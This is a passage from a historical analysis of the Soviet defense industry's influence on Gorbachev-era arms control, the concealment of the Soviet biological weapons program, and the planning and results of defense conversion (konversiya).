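The industry's best-documented win came late and was fairly small. In 1983 the Soviet Union had promised to stop testing anti-satellite weapons, which complicated work on one of them, IS-MU, but didn't end it. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to terminate the project to strengthen the Soviet position in the talks. The industry replied that the country would need IS-MU to destroy American missile-defense satellites, or could at least use it as leverage. The industry won and IS-MU entered service,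 though Russia retired it in August 1993. Podvig's evidence includes notes on meetings that Zaikov organized in February and March 1990 and a letter from Zaikov to Shevardnadze. Zaikov was supposed to broker arms cuts, but on this occasion he seems to have taken the weapons makers' side, or at least to have carried their case.

Podvig argues that Soviet leaders tried so hard to restrict SDI partly because they could not resist their own industry's demands to match it, and had little confidence that they could control the result. This describes 1985 reasonably well but fits 1987 poorly, because by then Gorbachev had a negotiation he wanted to protect, and the most ambitious space weapons lost their support within months. Podvig himself gives the dialogue with Washington much of the credit for providing an alternative to the industry's plans.

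### The nuclear test moratorium

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and called on the United States to do the same. Washington kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February 1987.

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the warheads, had an obvious interest in ending the moratorium on nuclear tests. Designers want to test a new warhead before the armed forces accept it, and the industry was modernizing most of its long-range missiles at the time. But this interest doesn't show that the ministry pressed for testing to resume. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarizes the arguments that Gorbachev's circle exchanged just before the first test, and the ministry does not appear in that summary. The officials who do appear treated the resumption of testing as settled and discussed how to limit the damage.

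Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies in the party leadership, wrote to him on 25 February proposing a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At Reykjavik the Soviet side had insisted on a single package that also covered strategic weapons and missile defense. Yakovlev argued mainly that Reagan was weak, his term was running out, and only a major initiative could produce an agreement in time. He added that the new tests would hurt the image of Gorbachev's reforms in Europe and that a dramatic offer would offset this. Shevardnadze told the Politburo much the same the next day, the day of the test, and it agreed to separate the intermediate-range missiles from the package.

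The General Staff did not object in principle to ending nuclear tests, at least on paper. The abolition plan that Akhromeyev's officers drafted in 1985 would have banned testing by all the nuclear powers in a stage beginning in 1990. The officers may have thought they were giving up nothing. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, they put the chances of American acceptance close to zero.

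Gorbachev softened the effect of the tests with a concession that led to the destruction of an entire class of Soviet missiles. Given Yakovlev's main argument, he probably would have made the concession anyway, but the tests help explain why he made it that week. If the warhead designers did lobby to resume testing, they got what they wanted, and the missile designers lost weapons partly as a result. But the same events would have followed if Akhromeyev had insisted on testing, or if Gorbachev had decided that a one-sided pause wasn't working. Without the ministry's papers, the moratorium can't be used as evidence for either view of the industry.

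### Who gave away the Oka?

The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev's supporters in the armed forces accepted the unequal numbers because the treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Many officers objected to including the SS-23 (Oka in Russian), a modern, highly mobile missile that the armed forces had only recently deployed. The treaty covered missiles with ranges of at least 500 kilometers, but the Oka had flown only 400 in tests. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of them.

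A design bureau in Kolomna, under the Ministry of the Defense Industry, had developed the Oka missile. In accounts sympathetic to the designers, politicians surrendered a weapon the treaty should never have covered. Missilery.info, a missile-history website, lists the Oka first among the political mistakes of the Soviet leadership. A 1987 protest from Kolomna would be much better evidence of what the bureau thought at the time. The complaint raises the questions of who agreed to include the missile and how far it could really fly.

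The documents largely support the critics on the decision itself. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, came to Moscow in April 1987 and pressed the Soviets to include the Oka in the treaty. He said the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe if the Oka was left out. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day.

Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but this time he arrived only after the discussion of shorter-range missiles was over. He and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko later wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately kept him out. Savranskaya and Blanton found from the transcripts that he took no part in either day's discussion of these missiles. Press reports gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze relied on the same impression in his memoirs, telling his critics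 to ask Akhromeyev, who had sat next to Gorbachev, why the Oka had to be eliminated.

Gorbachev didn't tell the Politburo either. At its session on 16 April he described his conversation with Shultz as "good but empty", and according to the National Security Archive the record contains nothing about specific Soviet concessions on shorter-range missiles. He announced the decision to the Politburo only on 9 July, nearly three months after he made the offer and four weeks after NATO accepted the elimination of both classes of missile. He said the decision would deal a blow to West Germany's Pershing missiles.

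By then Defense Minister Sokolov had called the concession a "state crime" and lost his job, officially because a Cessna had landed by Red Square. According to Akhromeyev, officers who raised the subject again were threatened with party discipline. The military leadership gave way about a week before the signing in Washington, and Kornienko recalled that some officials never signed the agreement.

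Gorbachev later described a smoother process in The Moscow Times (2012). He said the Group of Five, which included senior people from the Defense Ministry and the defense industry, reached a consensus that the Soviet Union should sign. That may well be true of the treaty as a whole, but his account leaves out the order of events on the Oka missile. Long before his own officials agreed to give it up, he had promised Shultz that the Soviet Union would do so.

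The evidence on range is less favorable to the critics. On 16 October 1987 the Big Five met under Zaikov to discuss what to tell the Americans. A background paper in Kataev's files put the Oka's actual range at up to 600 kilometers, with a modification called Oka-U. The Oka's developers and a few senior officers already knew that it could fly farther than 400 kilometers. The paper proposed hiding this from the Americans and continuing to call the Oka a 400-kilometer missile. It also suggested widening the treaty to cover all missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers, which would have included the planned American successor to the short-range Lance missile.

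The designers therefore had a case about the missile as tested, but a much weaker one about what it could become. An American negotiator was right to worry that a 400-kilometer missile might one day exceed 500. The October proposal was a sensible attempt to get something in return for a concession Gorbachev had already made.

Officers fought for the Oka far more visibly than industrialists did. Akhromeyev presented both the relevant items on 16 October. After the signing, members of the General Staff's treaty department complained at a party meeting about how the leadership had negotiated. The February 1988 report to Gorbachev on that meeting carried the names of Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov, Dobrynin and the KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, but not that of the VPK chairman. One report on a General Staff meeting is slim evidence, but it is hard to find industrialists arguing their own case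 anywhere in this dispute. Presumably they relied on Zaikov or left the argument to their customer, the military.

According to CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, the Kolomna bureau adapted the Oka's motor in the late 1980s for a replacement missile, the Iskander, which entered service in 2006. The armed forces needed a substitute, so the project may not have been compensation for losing the argument. It still kept the designers at work, but it did not save the Oka production line.

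Soviet leaders also briefly tried to use the Oka to bargain with NATO. In 1989, when NATO was considering a new missile to replace the Lance, Gorbachev remarked to American visitors that the Soviet Union had not yet destroyed all its Okas. Two days later Shevardnadze, who had conceded the missile, warned publicly that the Soviet Union might have to suspend the destruction if NATO went ahead, according to *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024).

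### Heavy missiles in START

The SS-18 was the largest Soviet intercontinental missile, and American planners feared that it could destroy US missiles in their silos. The START treaty halved the number of launchers for such heavy missiles. It also limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles (Nazarkin 2001, *Договор о сокращении и ограничении стратегических наступательных вооружений*). But it let the Soviet Union replace old SS-18s with better ones.

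American intelligence analysts thought Soviet missile designers would join the Strategic Rocket Forces in lobbying against any ban on ballistic missiles. Their paper, which Gates sent to the White House (*Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*), described the designers as national heroes whose industry would be hard to convert to other work. The analysts also guessed that some officers in the ground forces would enjoy seeing the rocket forces humbled. The forecast concerned a much more drastic proposal, the complete elimination of ballistic missiles, which the Americans had raised at Reykjavik. The Soviet side had sufficient reason to refuse that without any lobbying. As Nazarkin explains, it had no air bases near the United States, so it would have been at a disadvantage if both sides had relied on bombers instead.

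Gorbachev gave ground early on the limit itself. He told Shultz in October 1987 that he would accept a lower number of heavy missiles, and complained that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him. Podvig's study records no protest from the Ministry of General Machine Building or from Yuzhnoye, the bureau in Dnepropetrovsk that designed the SS-18. Kataev, who had come from the Dnepropetrovsk missile complex, had good reason to keep any such protest he received, but ten boxes of papers are a small sample.

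The industry's plans may explain why it was quiet. A January 1987 memo in Kataev's files examined four possible futures, and in two of them both superpowers cut their offensive forces by half. Soviet planners were therefore designing the next generation of missiles with a smaller force in mind about nine months before Gorbachev's offer to Shultz. They studied an SS-18 with eight separate second stages, which would have given a missile shield many more targets soon after launch, and silos that could withstand a pressure of 300 atmospheres. These were contingency measures in case the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and none went into effect. But the existing round of modernization, which had begun around 1983, continued.

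Podvig regards the countermeasure plans as extremely important in allowing the leadership to go ahead with reductions. Once designers could show that their missiles would get through a missile defense, he argues, the Soviet side effectively dropped the issue of SDI at the Washington summit in 1987. In late October 1987, though, Gorbachev was still asking Reagan for a ten-year pledge to stay in the ABM Treaty, and in Nazarkin's account the formal link between SDI and reductions survived until September 1989. The industry's reassurance seems to have made the leadership willing to consider cuts well before it made an agreement on them possible.

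Development of new missiles also continued. In 1989 the leadership ordered a single-warhead missile called Universal. It assigned the silo version to the Yuzhnoye bureau and the mobile version to the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology. Russia later deployed the missile as the Topol-M. American negotiators disliked mobile missiles and probably tried to ban them in START. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *A note on mobile missiles* (2021) translates an undated briefing note on the subject from Kataev's papers. Podvig, the translator, thinks the note dates from about 1990 but can't rule out 1988, so it is difficult to connect to any particular decision in the talks.

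The General Staff also wanted modern missiles that could survive an attack, so we can't tell from the continued modernization whose wishes counted. But the industry and the General Staff disagreed in one case described by Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the industry's main missile research institute. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes on an interview in which he said that he and his staff had designed a trigger known as Dead Hand. It would sense light, radiation and tremors from a nuclear attack and launch command missiles if the country's leaders were dead or cut off. His director and Baklanov, by then the party secretary for the defense industry, approved it. Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and according to Surikov the trigger never became a reality.

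This is one designer's memory of one device. If he remembered correctly, the chief of the General Staff could still refuse a weapon that the industry and its most senior party patron wanted. A project with that backing would have had much better prospects under Brezhnev, with Ustinov as defense minister.

### Conventional forces in Europe

Cuts to tanks and troops caused a louder quarrel, in which most of the resistance came from officers. Gelman's *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (1989) describes a campaign Shevardnadze began in July 1988 to break the General Staff's control over military policy. By the end of the year the Politburo had decided to withdraw six tank divisions and more than 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty.

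General Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the air defense forces, warned in February 1988 that any change in the army must be thought over a thousand times. A year later he broke party discipline by publicly protesting a cut in his own service. The new chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, admitted that many officers "dragged their feet" in planning a more defensive army. Gorbachev told the Soviet parliament in July 1989 that the marshals had asked him to keep in mind complaints that he was moving too sharply.

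According to Gelman, some officers may have welcomed the loss of tanks because it could free money for advanced technology, but others wanted to keep every tank they had. If the first group prevailed, a tank plant might lose orders while an electronics plant gained some, so the industry had no single interest to defend here either.

The dispute went on after 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. The Soviet armed forces had already moved large amounts of equipment east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply, and they then claimed that three army divisions newly assigned to coastal defense were exempt. The two sides settled the matter only in June 1991. These arguments were about where to keep existing weapons and how to count them, which are matters for a general staff. Manufacturers had little reason to care where the tanks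 they had already delivered were kept.

### Which view the disputes favor

None of these disputes shows the industry stopping a treaty, and here Command Economies Research's picture of an obedient industry fits better than Hines's. The industry's successes concerned particular weapons. The 1985 packages came when Gorbachev was new and had no agreement in prospect, and IS-MU survived in a field where no treaty with Washington was close. Once Gorbachev wanted a specific agreement, he gave up Skif's experiments, the Oka and half the heavy-missile launchers.

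Gorbachev deliberately avoided hearing objections to giving up the Oka missile until it was too late. The view that the industry was obedient therefore needs amending, because it implies that he heard objections and overruled them. If he had been sure of winning the argument in the Big Five, he would have had less reason to keep Akhromeyev out of the room. But the objectors he feared most were military officers. If the industry's ministers also opposed the concession, they left much less evidence of it.

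That could mean that they had little to say, that they said it to Zaikov in person, or that they saw no need to object while the next generation of missiles was safe. The present documents don't let us choose confidently among these explanations, which would lead us to expect different behavior from the industry under a treaty that also restricted research and new designs.

The gaps in the evidence are worst where the industry had the most at stake. Historians would need the files of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building for the test moratorium, and those of the Ministry of General Machine Building for the SS-18. Baklanov headed the latter ministry when Gorbachev and Reagan first discussed halving their strategic forces. A letter from him objecting to the limit on heavy missiles, and a reply promising new orders, would make the START case fit Hines's account much better.

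## The biological weapons program as hidden non-compliance

Missile designers lost the Oka because Gorbachev signed a treaty and carried it out. The Soviet Union had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972. From March 1975 the convention prohibited it from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but the Soviet program kept growing. Its managers had little reason to lobby against the convention, since for more than a decade it barely affected their work.

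### A weapons program in a civilian agency

The program dated from the 1920s, but its largest expansion followed a decision by the leadership sometime between 1969 and 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised both the Politburo and the VPK. Ovchinnikov worried that Soviet biology was falling behind the West's. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum proposing a long-term weapons effort on the scale of the nuclear program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the source for this account, had heard about the memorandum from friends and never read it. Several scientists from the program said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted money and influence. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten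 new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

This resembles Hines's account of the missile makers, in which a supplier finds a military reason for work he already wants to do. But Ovchinnikov also needed the approval of the General Staff, which Zilinskas considers the final judge of such proposals. General Yefim Smirnov was the program's main advocate there. The party and government then approved the work in joint decrees in 1973, 1981 and 1985, according to a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, who called the subject "biosecurity". Major missile programs got the same kind of decree, so the people who broke the convention were carrying out the state's orders rather than defying it.

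The government created Biopreparat, the program's main civilian organization, in April 1974, two years after it signed the convention. Biopreparat belonged to the Main Directorate of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian body outside the nine defense-industry ministries, and eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its customer was the 15th Directorate, a small group of officers who managed the military side of the program. The Ministry of Defense also had three biological weapons institutes, and the VPK supervised the whole program.

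An employee's clearance determined what he was told about the work. Outsiders were officially told that an institute did civilian research, which made up about 15 percent of its work. People with more access heard that it worked on defenses against biological attack, which the convention allows. Only a small group officially knew about the weapons. At one institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

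The KGB also told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. President Nixon had ended the American program in November 1969. A Soviet delegation visited the program's former buildings in August 1972, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the Americans had stopped, but did not necessarily pass this on. American agencies had made matters worse with a covert disinformation effort, which for a while included a false claim that the United States had kept a secret program. They ended the effort in mid-1971, and no available Politburo document mentions it.

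Most of what historians know about the program comes from its civilian side. According to Zilinskas, the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive, and Biopreparat's scientists lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. Many of those scientists say nobody told them about the convention, but they have a reason to say so. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

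The interviews behind Hines's argument are not useful as evidence about the biological weapons program. Zilinskas found neither "biology" nor "biological" in the two volumes of the study, although some interviewees must have known about the program's first defector. This omission is a good reason not to treat the interviews as a full account of what the industry did in secret.

### What officials told each other, 1986 to 1990

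By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to get rid of the weapons. Kataev's papers show that it set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment for filling munitions. The Ministry of Defense and Biopreparat then kept obtaining extensions into 1990. Advanced research never stopped, and some production continued. Meanwhile the Soviet government kept declaring to other members of the convention that its program was purely defensive.

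In late October 1989 Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and began to describe the system. British officials quietly told the Americans. President Bush did not raise the matter when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December, but officials in Moscow understood what Pasechnik could reveal and began to prepare for questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translated documents from Kataev's papers that follow the argument in Moscow over the next eight months.

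In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. An internal note of 19 December 1989 recorded a high-level decision to keep to this explanation, but it also included a hint that the military compound might have been involved. At least some senior officials therefore knew that the explanation they were defending was doubtful.

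On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft Central Committee resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States on biological weapons. Defense Minister Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims never to have had biological weapons. These reasons seem inconsistent, since it is hard to see how an exchange could have contradicted the claims if they were true.

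Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the ministry dropped the passage. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Kataev, complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. They objected to who had seen the proposal, which suggests that clearance mattered more than rank in this field. Kataev was helping to protect the secret here, so he is a less detached witness than he seems in the missile disputes.

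The British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. They told Shevardnadze's first deputy that their governments had information about a large secret program. Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze the next day, at Gorbachev's request.

Zaikov admitted in his letter to Gorbachev that by 1985, ten years after the convention came into force, the program had produced "12 recipes and means for using them". But he also wrote that the Americans were doing similar work, and Hoffman considers Zaikov's history of the program very selective. Hoffman judges the letter to be evidence that Soviet officials lied to each other and to their president as well as to foreigners. The letter is good evidence that Gorbachev knew by 15 May that there had been a weapons program. It doesn't show whether he had known earlier, since leaders sometimes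 ask for written summaries of what they already know.

Gorbachev received a private letter on biological weapons from the secretary responsible for the defense industry, but ordinary arms control, including missiles, went through a different channel. That same day, Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov, Kryuchkov of the KGB, Yakovlev and an official named V. L. Koblov signed a joint note on the coming talks with Secretary of State Baker. The CPSU Politburo (1990) approved the negotiating instructions on 16 May.

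On 17 May Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper on the program during a drive to a monastery. Baker remembered Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze about the program two days before, so either Shevardnadze had not read the letter or he was pretending not to know.

Bush raised the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Margaret Thatcher's briefing for her meeting with Gorbachev a few days later also listed it as a topic, according to the catalogue of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files* (2016). Baker handed over another paper in July.

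The VPK and Biopreparat themselves wrote a reply to the May protest. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. By Alibekov's account, Karpov said he knew who Alibekov was and that "none of what is written here is true". Alibekov defected in 1992 and wrote a book about the program, so he may have made the exchange more dramatic than it was. If his account is roughly right, the Foreign Ministry was by then passing on a denial that one of its own deputy ministers didn't believe.

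Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to draft Shevardnadze's answer to Baker. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), is among Kataev's papers. It has Shevardnadze say that nobody in the Soviet Union was breaching the convention "at present", and then, "We have no biological weapons." Both statements reappear in *Biological weapons*, the talking points he took to the meeting on 1 August.

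The drafters seem to have chosen the present tense carefully, because it spared Shevardnadze from saying anything about the previous fifteen years. The sentence about weapons may have been close to true if the military had destroyed most of the stockpile by then, but the statement about current activity was false, since the research had continued. In the draft, Shevardnadze also tells Baker that the "political leadership" had looked into compliance. If that was more than a diplomatic phrase, it tied Gorbachev to the answer.

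Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, writing that Baker might have had some doubts about his honesty over an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell.

### Deceived or complicit?

The case that the industry and the military deceived Gorbachev depends mostly on Zaikov's letter and the repeated extensions. Anyone checking Zaikov's version would have had to ask the Ministry of Defense, the KGB or the VPK, all of which were helping to keep the secret. Zilinskas adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff, which passed the figures to the Politburo and so won money for projects the industry and its generals favored. Briefings about an American program would have served the same purpose.

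The program's lack of an obvious use also suggests that it may have existed mainly to support its own institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that nobody has explained whom the weapons were meant for, or in what circumstances. But the military files are closed, so the missing explanation could also mean that a serious war plan is still secret.

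There is stronger evidence that the leadership knew the program existed. The 1973 and 1981 decrees came from the top of the party and government. A third came in 1985. Gorbachev took office that March and would normally have signed it if it was issued after that, but without the exact date this is only suggestive. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before the May 1990 letter unclear. But the Politburo's discussion in 1986 makes it hard to believe he knew nothing, because he led the Politburo when it was setting a deadline for destroying the stockpiles.

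That deadline also counts against the idea that he simply protected the program, since a leader who wanted to keep the weapons would not have needed a timetable for getting rid of them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) concludes that Gorbachev tried to end it, but that the American and British governments never got clear evidence that he had succeeded.

The two readings probably describe different things. Gorbachev very likely knew from 1986 that the Soviet Union had biological weapons, and he certainly knew from May 1990 that it had developed them. But he may well not have known how much research was going on or how little his orders had changed it. The denials after May 1990 are harder to excuse, because he and Shevardnadze had Zaikov's written admission when Shevardnadze answered Baker.

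Gorbachev had reasons to let the denials stand. Later in 1990 he relied on the KGB and the armed forces for political support, and an admission would have damaged his credibility in the other arms talks. The British and American governments wanted to settle the matter quietly and avoid weakening him further. Because they kept it quiet, he also did not have to choose publicly between his generals and his foreign partners.

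### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a convention with verification provisions and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. Other members could ask questions but had no right to conduct inspections.

In practice this meant years of correspondence. The United States asked the Soviet government in July 1988 for more information about the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the facility there, according to a US State Department cable (1989). It was still asking the following year, and in another message the State Department quoted the Soviet government's own words about "openness and trust". American experts disagreed about what had happened. According to the National Security Archive, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson doubted that a leak had caused the deaths, partly because the intelligence consisted mostly of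 second-hand reports. A visit to the site could have settled much of this, but without one the Soviet cover story had respectable defenders abroad.

The best evidence that inspection would have made a difference comes from the 1986 discussion. The Politburo took up the stockpiles because talks on a separate chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreigners visiting Soviet sites. The biological convention had not brought this about in eleven years. But the Politburo's timetable covered only stocks and filling lines, which visitors might recognize. The research continued because it was easier to explain away as defensive.

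Some specialists doubt that inspectors could ever verify a ban on biological weapons. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* calls verification difficult, if not impossible, because the same equipment and materials have peaceful uses, and notes that the United States withdrew its support for a draft inspection protocol in 2001 partly for this reason. The first American and British visits, in January 1991, offer some evidence for and against this view. The visitors could not prove a violation to Moscow's satisfaction, but they left more suspicious than they had arrived. They saw only the civilian half of the program, and according to *Nuclear blindness*, Western experts were never able to enter the Ministry of Defense's facilities.

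In the missile talks, American negotiators knew roughly what the Soviet Union had and could ask it to give up particular weapons. Soviet officials then had to argue about whether to agree. The Foreign Ministry could spend months trying to end the anti-satellite project IS-MU because it knew the project existed and took part in the discussions about it. When Karpov tried something far more modest on biological weapons, Central Committee staff told him he had no right to mention them.

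The absence of industrialists from the treaty disputes is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems, because an industry that can continue its work in secret has no need to oppose a treaty and will leave few objections in the negotiating files. Continuing in secret required, at least at first, a state willing to violate the treaty. By the late 1980s the leadership wanted the stockpiles destroyed, but the military and Biopreparat could still delay the destruction and keep the research, because the people who reported on compliance also did the work.

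## What konversiya planned and what it produced

Konversiya was public, unlike the biological weapons program, but in both cases the people who did the work helped to report on it. The VPK helped draft the conversion program, and many of the published results came from officials who ran the industry. They usually gave those results in rubles, which makes it hard to tell how many more goods the plants made.

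### The food-machinery plants, 1988

The defense industry's first new task was to take over civilian factories. Most came from a struggling ministry that made household appliances and machinery for food processing and light industry. *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1990), a RAND study, reconstructs the events from the Soviet press. In October 1987 the Central Committee held a conference on food processing. In November someone telephoned the ministry's party secretary to say that a party meeting on its reorganization was "not expedient", and the secretary guessed that a decision was coming. The government abolished the ministry on 1 March 1988 and gave most of its plants to the defense ministries.

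The number of plants is uncertain. Command Economies Research puts it at about 250 in one chapter and 188 in another, while Alexander counts 220 of the ministry's 260. The figures may differ only because each author defined "plant" differently.

Prime Minister Ryzhkov said that 60 percent of the equipment in the plants transferred to the defense ministries was worn out, and the ministries found that the plants could make only about a third of what the plan required. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons, assigned 40 of its own enterprises to help the ten it had received. It also designed a small cheese-making plant. The official at the state agriculture committee who ordered ten of them signed a request for 2,300 two weeks later. The Minister of the Aviation Industry promised modern macaroni production lines within a year.

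In October 1988 Ryzhkov complained that the ministers had wasted time "dividing up the factories". The industry had not yet given anything up, and had gained plants and workers. Alexander estimated that civilian goods already made up 40 to 45 percent of its output in 1988, including about three percentage points from the transferred plants. Some of the growth in the industry's civilian production therefore reflected only a change in which ministry reported the output.

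### The cuts of 1989

Gorbachev had strong domestic reasons to go further. The CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Soviet Economy in 1988* (1989) estimated that the economy had grown by only about 1.5 percent that year. The budget deficit was pushing up inflation, and angry shoppers had confronted Gorbachev during his trip to Siberia. He responded with a 1989 plan that favored consumer goods and with the first cut in state investment since the Second World War. The agencies thought that moving resources from defense to consumption could help a good deal but would be "no easy task" in such an inefficient economy.

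On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people in two years. He also promised to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from Europe (*Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*). He was much more cautious about conversion, offering to draw up a national plan and, during 1989, to prepare trial plans for "two or three defense enterprises".

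NATO's chronology dates the announcement of the spending cuts to 18 January 1989, about six weeks after this speech: 14.2 percent off defense spending and 19.5 percent off the production of arms and military equipment. Alexander says that Gorbachev gave the size of the cuts in the speech itself, but its passage on disarmament contains no such percentages. A decree of 21 March ordered the reduction in spending for 1989–90. When Gorbachev made the defense budget public later that year, he proposed a 14 percent cut over 1990–91, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Cites Costs of Military*, so the deadline seems to have slipped by a year.

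The cuts reached the factories before any conversion plan did. At a round table in March 1989, one plant director said he had heard in December that the state was canceling an order. Another had lost an order that same month. A deputy defense minister could cite only a "partially elaborated" plan for using the idle capacity. A missile designer with 32 years' experience learned at a large meeting that "no one now needed what I had been doing all my life".

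How much the government really cut depends on who was counting.

| Source | Period | Change in defense spending |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's pledge | Two years | Down 14.2% |
| Soviet budget | 1989 to 1990 | Down 8% |
| Pentagon estimate | 1988 to 1989 | Down 4 to 5% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency estimate | 1989 and 1990 | Down 6% a year after inflation |

The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991), comes to a cut of almost 12 percent over two years, close to the pledge. But the Pentagon estimated that Soviet spending had risen by about 3 percent a year between 1985 and 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). If both estimates are right, spending in 1990 was only about 3 percent lower than when Gorbachev took office.

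Some plants lost much more than the average. The Pentagon estimated that tank production halved in 1989, to about 1,700. Production had risen between 1986 and 1988, according to figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the fall started from a high level. For 1990 the government planned to buy 60 percent fewer military helicopters, 20 percent less ammunition and 12 percent fewer fixed-wing aircraft than in 1989. Total spending on equipment was to drop by only 2.1 billion rubles, roughly 7 percent of the 30 billion or so that Baklanov had given as annual sales to the armed forces.

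### The State Program

The new Soviet parliament told the government to finish a national conversion plan by the end of 1989. The draft State Program, which ran to 1995, reached Gorbachev's Presidential Council only on 28 September 1990. The Supreme Soviet had still not passed it when ministries began to carry it out.

Officials from the VPK, the Ministry of Defense and the defense departments of Gosplan wrote the konversiya program. The Ministry of Defense listed the weapons it would no longer buy, and Gosplan built the program around that list. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tough Conversion for Russia's Armsmakers* identifies Yuri Glyibin, a veteran defense-industry official, as the head of the drafting group. No civilian customer, such as the trade or agriculture ministry, appears among the drafters.

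The plan's priorities changed during drafting. In August 1989 Belousov, the VPK chairman, listed ten fields for conversion, starting with equipment for farming and food processing, then machinery for light industry. Soviet consumers needed these most, though missile and aircraft plants were least prepared to make them. Industry leaders publicly supported conversion, but they wanted each plant to make civilian goods close to its military ones, and they warned against a "frying pan" conversion. The final plan put electronics first and equipment for light and food industry fourth. It allotted about two-thirds of the investment to electronics, communications, civil aircraft and other advanced products.

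This change is the clearest sign of the industry's influence on the program, but it doesn't indicate sabotage. It probably made sense for electronics plants to make electronics, and the leadership, which also wanted computers and telephones, might have accepted the change without much pressure.

The program allotted 40 billion rubles of investment over five years, with 31 billion for new capacity to make civilian goods and 8.9 billion for conversion proper, the retooling of existing lines. The industry's leaders had asked for 63 billion, with 50 billion for new capacity and 13 billion for conversion proper. They apparently did not get the full sum, but new capacity took just under 80 percent of the money in both their request and the program.

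Command Economies Research objects that most of this money had nothing to do with conversion. A defense ministry that builds a new television factory has expanded while keeping all its weapons-making capacity. Retooling was also the better investment by the planners' own figures. Each ruble spent on it would add 1.50 rubles to civilian output by 1995, compared with about one ruble for new capacity. But planners could not simply move the money to retooling, because most plants would still make weapons, though fewer of them, and so had few production lines to spare.

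Research and development would cost about another 58 billion rubles, which brought the total to almost 100 billion. About 55 billion of the total was to come from the state budget and 43 billion from the defense plants. The program set aside 800 million rubles for workers who lost their jobs, including 250 million for retraining.

Command Economies Research doubted that either could pay. It assumed a 15 percent profit on the industry's expected output for 1991–95, about 750 billion rubles. After taxes and other deductions, it estimated that the plants would have at most 36 billion rubles to spend on civilian production, 7 billion too little. For the state's share, it used a calculation by Vladimir Fal'tsman, one of its contributors, that annual military spending would be 10 billion rubles lower in 1995 than in 1990. If the savings grew evenly, they would total 30 billion over the five years,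 a little more than half of what the program needed. This estimate relies on the official defense budget, and a larger true budget would have left more to save.

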